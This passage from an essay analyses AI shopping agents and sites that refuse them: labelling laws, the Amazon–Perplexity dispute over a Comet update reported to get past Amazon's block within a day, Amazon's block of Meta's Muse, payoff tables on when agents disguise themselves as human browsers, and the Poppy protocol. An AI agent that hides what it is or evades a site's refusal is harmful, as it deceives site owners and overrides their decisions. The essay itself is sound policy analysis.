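A narrower law would require providers to make their agents disclose, in every request or message, that they are agents and which company provides them. This would meet Amazon's demand for openness but not its demand that agents accept a refusal, because the law wouldn't require them to leave.

The labelling rule is by far the easiest of these rules to check. A regulator could send the ten most popular agents to a website it controls and look for the label. An agent either sends the label or doesn't, so nobody would need to argue about what "buying" means or whether the owner had chosen the refusal. The provider would pay for a small software change and any fine. The label need not identify the user, which would protect her privacy.

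Labels might be most useful to people without websites. An email program could sort labeled messages into a separate folder, and a code hosting platform could let maintainers filter labeled submissions. Someone answering a labeled phone call would at least know that the caller was an AI agent.

In practice, though, requiring agents to identify themselves could give sites a general right to exclude them, because a site can block whatever it can recognize. Amazon could turn away every labeled agent, and a shop could charge labeled agents $110 for shoes that cost everyone else $100. Some research also depends on not being recognized. The Electronic Frontier Foundation describes how ProPublica's reporters wrote a program that imitated a shopper without a Prime membership, and found that Amazon's algorithm was hiding the best deals from many customers. If the program had identified itself, Amazon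 could have shown it the good deals.

An exception for research would deal with that last problem. The EU already has one for text and data mining, and the Knight Institute has asked Congress for a safe harbor for public-interest research that protects privacy. The other problems require limits on when a site may turn away an agent that has honestly identified itself.

### A right to exclude with reasons

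A law could set that limit by letting large sites refuse an identified agent only on certain grounds, such as security, fraud, excessive load or the hoarding of scarce goods. Losing ad revenue or wanting customers to use the site's own assistant would not be enough. European payment rules already work roughly like this for banks.

A bank could probably refuse to let an agent move money using a customer's password, because it can't tell the agent from a thief. It would have a harder time refusing an agent that had its own credentials and asked the customer to confirm each payment. A volunteer project whose server keeps failing could use its logs to justify refusing crawlers. A retailer's objection to price comparison would not be enough to justify a refusal.

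A company could easily use security as an excuse to refuse a rival's software, because it can nearly always find some risk in it. Requiring evidence would help, as it did when the Ninth Circuit found Amazon's evidence of cybersecurity risks limited. The agent's provider would also have good reason to challenge weak refusals, because it loses business with each refusal. Unjustified refusals would therefore be fairly easy to detect. A limited right to exclude would still not work well without the duty to identify, which is needed to detect agents that ignore justified refusals.

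The main practical argument against the design is that disputes would cost money. A regulator would need staff who understand both payments and bot detection, and a decision could take months, with the agent shut out or the harm continuing in the meantime. One compromise is to let a refusal stand while the regulator considers it, but fine companies that repeatedly refuse without evidence. Another is to require reasons only from businesses above a certain size, as California's privacy law exempts small ones. Individuals and small sites would then keep their general right to refuse.

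When an agent has already done harm, the order used in the payment rules is again sensible. The provider would compensate the third party first, because it is easier to find than the user and can carry insurance. It could then recover the money from a user who had given the agent a dishonest instruction. Victor's shop would get its money from agent.example, which knows who Victor is.

This works only if there is a provider. Someone who assembles an agent from open-source software and runs it at home can leave out the label, ignore the refusal and go without insurance. The law could make that person liable, but the shop would have to find them first.

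## Will blocking and evasion escalate?

Blocking and evasion will probably escalate where a site refuses every agent and the agent runs on the customer's own computer. Such an agent would be refused if it identified itself, and it risks little by hiding what it is. Such an escalation has already happened between Amazon and Perplexity. Amazon's dispute with Meta has been calmer so far, and many other companies seem more interested in making deals.

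### Amazon and Perplexity's Comet

The dispute over Comet followed a broken agreement, at least in Amazon's account. In November 2024 Amazon objected to Perplexity's earlier shopping tool, "Buy with Pro". Kaba, Amazon's lawyer, writes that Perplexity agreed to keep its agents out of the store unless the two companies reached terms. The table shows what happened in 2025, according to PPC Land, which relies largely on Amazon's complaint:

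| Date | Move |
| --- | --- |
| 9 July | Perplexity releases Comet to subscribers who pay $200 a month. |
| 4 August | Amazon tells Perplexity that Comet's agent may not use the store. Perplexity's chief business officer replies that Comet is not "agentic". |
| 19 August | Amazon puts up a barrier to keep the agent out of customers' accounts. |
| 20 August | Perplexity releases an update that gets past the barrier. |
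| 12 and 29 September | Amazon complains to Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas. |
| 2 October | Perplexity makes Comet free for everyone. |
| 31 October | Amazon sends a cease-and-desist letter, and sues four days later. |

The timing of the update is suspicious, but only Amazon's side has described its purpose. In its public reply, Perplexity argued that customers' passwords stay on their own devices, that easier shopping means more sales, and that Amazon really wants to show people more ads.

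Evading Amazon's block on Comet's agent was much cheaper than building it. Amazon says that "numerous" engineers spent significant time working out how to tell the agent from ordinary customers, and a Comet update undid their work within a day. Amazon put its damages at well over $260,000, about what it earned from advertising every two minutes that quarter. A small shop probably couldn't afford even one such attempt at blocking, though Amazon could afford many more.

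Since then, Amazon has won an injunction, lost it on appeal and filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. MediaPost reports that, for now, Perplexity may keep shopping on Amazon for its users. It is unclear whether Amazon is still trying to block Comet by technical means.

### Amazon and Meta's Muse

Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse soon after Meta released the agent in September 2026. Meta declined, and Amazon started blocking Muse on the evening of 20 September. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reported the block that night. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw the notice about Amazon's Conditions of Use.

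According to Constantin, Amazon says that Meta never told it Muse would use the store, that Muse doesn't identify itself, and that it appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta said when it launched Muse that the agent "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", because it can use them from secure storage without seeing them. Both accounts could be true, since Meta may hold a password that its AI model never reads. But that assurance wouldn't satisfy a company that doesn't want Meta to have the password at all.

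Neither Amazon nor Meta appears to have backed down. *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026) described Amazon as still blocking agents in mid-October, and TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too. There seem to be no reports of Meta changing Muse to get past the block. Instead, Meta announced a standard for dealings between agents and businesses on 6 October, with Walmart among its partners.

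Part of the reason may be that Muse runs on computers that Meta controls, so an update can't easily make it look like a customer at home, as Comet does. Meta also has more to lose from a public fight over evasion, and Constantin notes that Meta and Amazon are business partners. But the block began only in September, so it is too early to conclude that Meta won't try to evade it.

### When does honesty pay?

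An example with made-up payoffs shows why a site's policy affects whether agents identify themselves. Suppose an agent can either sign its requests, so that the site knows whose it is, or disguise itself as a person. If it signs, it gains 3 when the site admits it and 0 when the site blocks it. If it disguises itself, the site challenges it with checks and puzzles, and it gains 1 on average.

| Site's policy | Agent signs | Agent disguises itself |
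| --- | --- | --- |
| Admits signed agents | 3 | 1 |
| Blocks signed agents | 0 | 1 |

An agent does better by signing at a site that admits signed agents and by disguising itself at a site that blocks them. A site that blocks every signed agent loses the honest visitors and keeps the disguised ones, which are harder to control. Accidental blocks have the same effect, because an agent gains nothing from signing if a filter then blocks it by mistake. *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (Parvez, 2026) reports that sites sometimes mistake agents for scrapers.

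Software can easily sign at one site and not at another, so a provider would do better by signing at sites that admit signed agents and disguising its agent at the rest than by using one policy everywhere. If it had to choose one policy for the whole web, signing would be better than disguise as long as more than a third of sites admitted signed agents. In Ginzburg's test, 74% of sites didn't block assistants that identified themselves, so signing everywhere would earn an average of about 2.2. Under that constraint, a few sites could block signed agents without driving providers to disguise them.

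A site can make signing worthwhile without admitting agents everywhere. If a shop let signed agents read its product pages but not buy anything, and that access was worth 2 to them, they would still do better by signing than by disguising themselves.

This doesn't work as well with local agents, because sites rarely catch them. Suppose a disguised visit is worth 3 if it succeeds and 0 if the site catches it. An average of 1 means the site catches two out of three disguised visits. If it catches only one in ten local agents, disguise is worth 2.7 on average, so the shop's offer of 2 is no longer enough. Even full admission is only slightly better than disguise, and a strict rate limit could make it worse than disguise.

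Penalties have the same weakness. A penalty of 1.5 per agent caught reduces the average value of disguise to 0 when the site catches two out of three disguised agents, but the penalty would have to be 27 if the site caught only one in ten.

### What makes escalation more or less likely?

These incentives differ from site to site. Agents have more reason to persist where a visit is valuable, such as in a shopping account, than where they want only one page out of many. A local agent can easily disguise itself by sending the same browser name as Chrome. Amazon says in its complaint that other browsers with built-in agents use their own names, so Perplexity evidently could have done the same.

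The appeals court's decision in Amazon's case has made it less risky for providers of local agents to disguise those agents, but Rijo goes too far in concluding that no statute lets retailers bar this traffic.

Repeated dealings should discourage evasion, since a provider that deceives a site may later want its cooperation. This didn't deter Perplexity, which allegedly resumed shopping on Amazon less than a year after agreeing to stop. A well-known provider with many business partners has more to lose from deceiving a site.

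Both sides can also gain from cooperation. In September 2025 Chris Jones of PSE Consulting said that almost all the merchants his firm spoke to were very keen to work with agents, according to PPC Land. The firm's contacts aren't a random sample of merchants, and he spoke a year before the wave of blocking in autumn 2026. Still, a shop that mainly wants sales has less reason to refuse an agent than Amazon, which also sells ads aimed at human visitors.

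Clear liability would make cooperation easier. If a provider had to pay for its agent's mistakes, banks and shops would have less reason to block the agent. They would need to know whose agent it was to claim compensation, so they might admit only agents that identified themselves.

### More of the web behind logins

Sites may start requiring an account for pages that anyone can now read. The news site 404 Media has already asked readers to register before reading its articles. US law also gives sites a reason to do this, because hacking claims are weak for public pages, and a customer who opens an account can agree to terms that forbid agents.

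A login doesn't stop an agent that has the password, so sites with more at stake will probably go further, as JPMorgan and Schwab have with their read-only connections. Requiring an account makes sense for a bank, whose customers all have one. It would be worse for the web in general, because people could no longer read anonymously and search engines would find fewer pages.

### Access by payment or contract

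Some sites will admit agents that pay or have a contract. Yelp already admits only agents that pay for its data. On 4 August 2026, Cloudflare announced wallets that let agents pay for what they use, along with an optional identity. Paid access already existed for crawlers, but Cloudflare extended it to any program and any kind of resource (Manic, 2026, *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access*).

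Charging agents for access suits publishers and data companies best. Daodu points out that Amazon and JPMorgan still block agents, even though agents can already pay in stablecoins (cryptocurrencies tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar). An agent that can pay may still be using a stolen password.

PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) reports that agents can now fill a cart and pay for it, but that individual retailers are deciding how, or whether, to let them in. Meta and Walmart can manage separate contracts, but a new agent company can't negotiate with thousands of shops, so it would have more reason to disguise its agent.

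### A shared standard for agents and businesses

A shared standard could replace many of those contracts. The most ambitious attempt so far is the Personal Agent Protocol (nicknamed Poppy), which Meta announced on 6 October 2026 with Sierra, a maker of AI customer service agents. PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026) lists the other developers as Genesys, Instinct, Rocket, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart.

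The Personal Agent Protocol site describes the present choice as "all or nothing": a company blocks the agent, or the agent signs in as the customer and can do anything she can. The protocol adds options in between. At the shoe shop, it would work like this:

1. The agent reads a file called poppy.json on the shop's site, which explains how to connect and sign in.
2. It starts a guest session, in which it can check whether a pair of shoes is in stock.
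3. If the task requires an account, the customer signs in on the shop's own page and gives the agent read-only or write access. The agent never needs her password, although the shop may choose to accept it.
4. The agent then uses the shop's website, its software interface or its own AI agent, all within the same session. The customer or the shop can withdraw access later.

A shop that wants agents to read its product pages but not buy could apparently offer guest sessions and no write access. Its server would enforce the limit, so the shop wouldn't have to trust the agent to obey. But this works only for agents that use the protocol, so one that logs in with the customer's password through an ordinary browser can still avoid the limit.

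The draft is also basic. poppy.md's *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026), an independent tracker, reports that version 0.1 came out on 9 October with only the two levels of account access. The draft doesn't cover payments or finer permissions, so a customer can't use it to let her agent spend up to $100 and do nothing else. Sierra announced 35 more design partners that day, including OpenAI, Cloudflare, Visa and Mastercard. Amazon, Google and Anthropic were not among the named partners as of the tracker's last check on 11 October.

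Amazon's absence matters most for the disputes above, because a standard can't settle one with a company that doesn't use it. Poppy also has competitors. According to the tracker, it overlaps heavily with a standard from Visa and Cloudflare and another from the AI companies Decagon and Instinct. All four companies are also on Poppy's partner lists, so they may be waiting to see which standard wins.

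Neely (2026), in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*, prefers an open standard to a dozen private ones but expects companies to make money from what surrounds it. Most customers will accept the recommended permissions, so whoever sets those defaults will have considerable power. He also asks whether an agent without certification will still be able to reach a business. If not, small providers will be back in the bottom row of the payoff table, where they do better by disguising their agents than by identifying them honestly.

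Even so, Poppy offers the best chance of reducing escalation at ordinary shops, because it rewards honesty without requiring a shop to admit agents everywhere. Banks will probably prefer connections they control, publishers may prefer payment, and some large sites will probably keep refusing agents altogether.

### Does blocking stop working once agents are the majority?

Cloudflare argues that sites won't be able to refuse hosted agents for long. Rijo explains that a site could once block a VPN or cloud browser and ask visitors to switch it off, but Cloudflare writes that this "stops working when the majority of traffic is agentic". Industry expert Karsten Weide, quoted in PPC Land, similarly calls blocking shopping bots "a losing defensive battle". Poppy's developers also don't think the present contest between detection and evasion can last.

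The available figures don't show how close that majority is. DeveloperZine's *AIエージェント向けのWebと実行環境は、人間向けと何が違うのか*, a Japanese report on a Cloudflare briefing in August 2026, puts bots at about 60% of requests for web pages and the growth in AI agent traffic at about 1,700% in a year. The 60% includes crawlers, so it isn't the agents' share. The growth figure means that agent traffic is about 18 times what it was, but it doesn't give the current size. If other traffic stayed the same, an agent share of 0.1% a year earlier would now be about 2%, and a share of 2% would now be about 27%.

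Even if agents made up most of a site's traffic, that alone would not make blocking them impractical. Spam made up more than half of all email for years, and blocking it remained practical because hardly anyone wanted it. But many agents bring customers, so a site should count the customers it would lose by blocking them.

Suppose 100 people want shoes. Seventy visit the shop themselves and open 10 pages each, while 30 send agents that open 30 pages each. Agents make 900 of the 1,600 requests, or 56%, for 30% of the customers. If the shop blocks the agents and 20 of those 30 customers order for themselves instead, it loses 10 sales. That may be too many for a shop with close competitors. Amazon might lose only two or three, since many of its customers pay for Prime. A bank's customers are even less likely to leave over a blocked agent.

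So blocking will become impractical for some sites before agents are the majority, and may remain practical for others long afterward. Cloudflare's products fit this view better than its prediction does. One day before it published the prediction, Cloudflare announced new controls that let site owners block personal agents, in *See the agents, set the terms* (2026).
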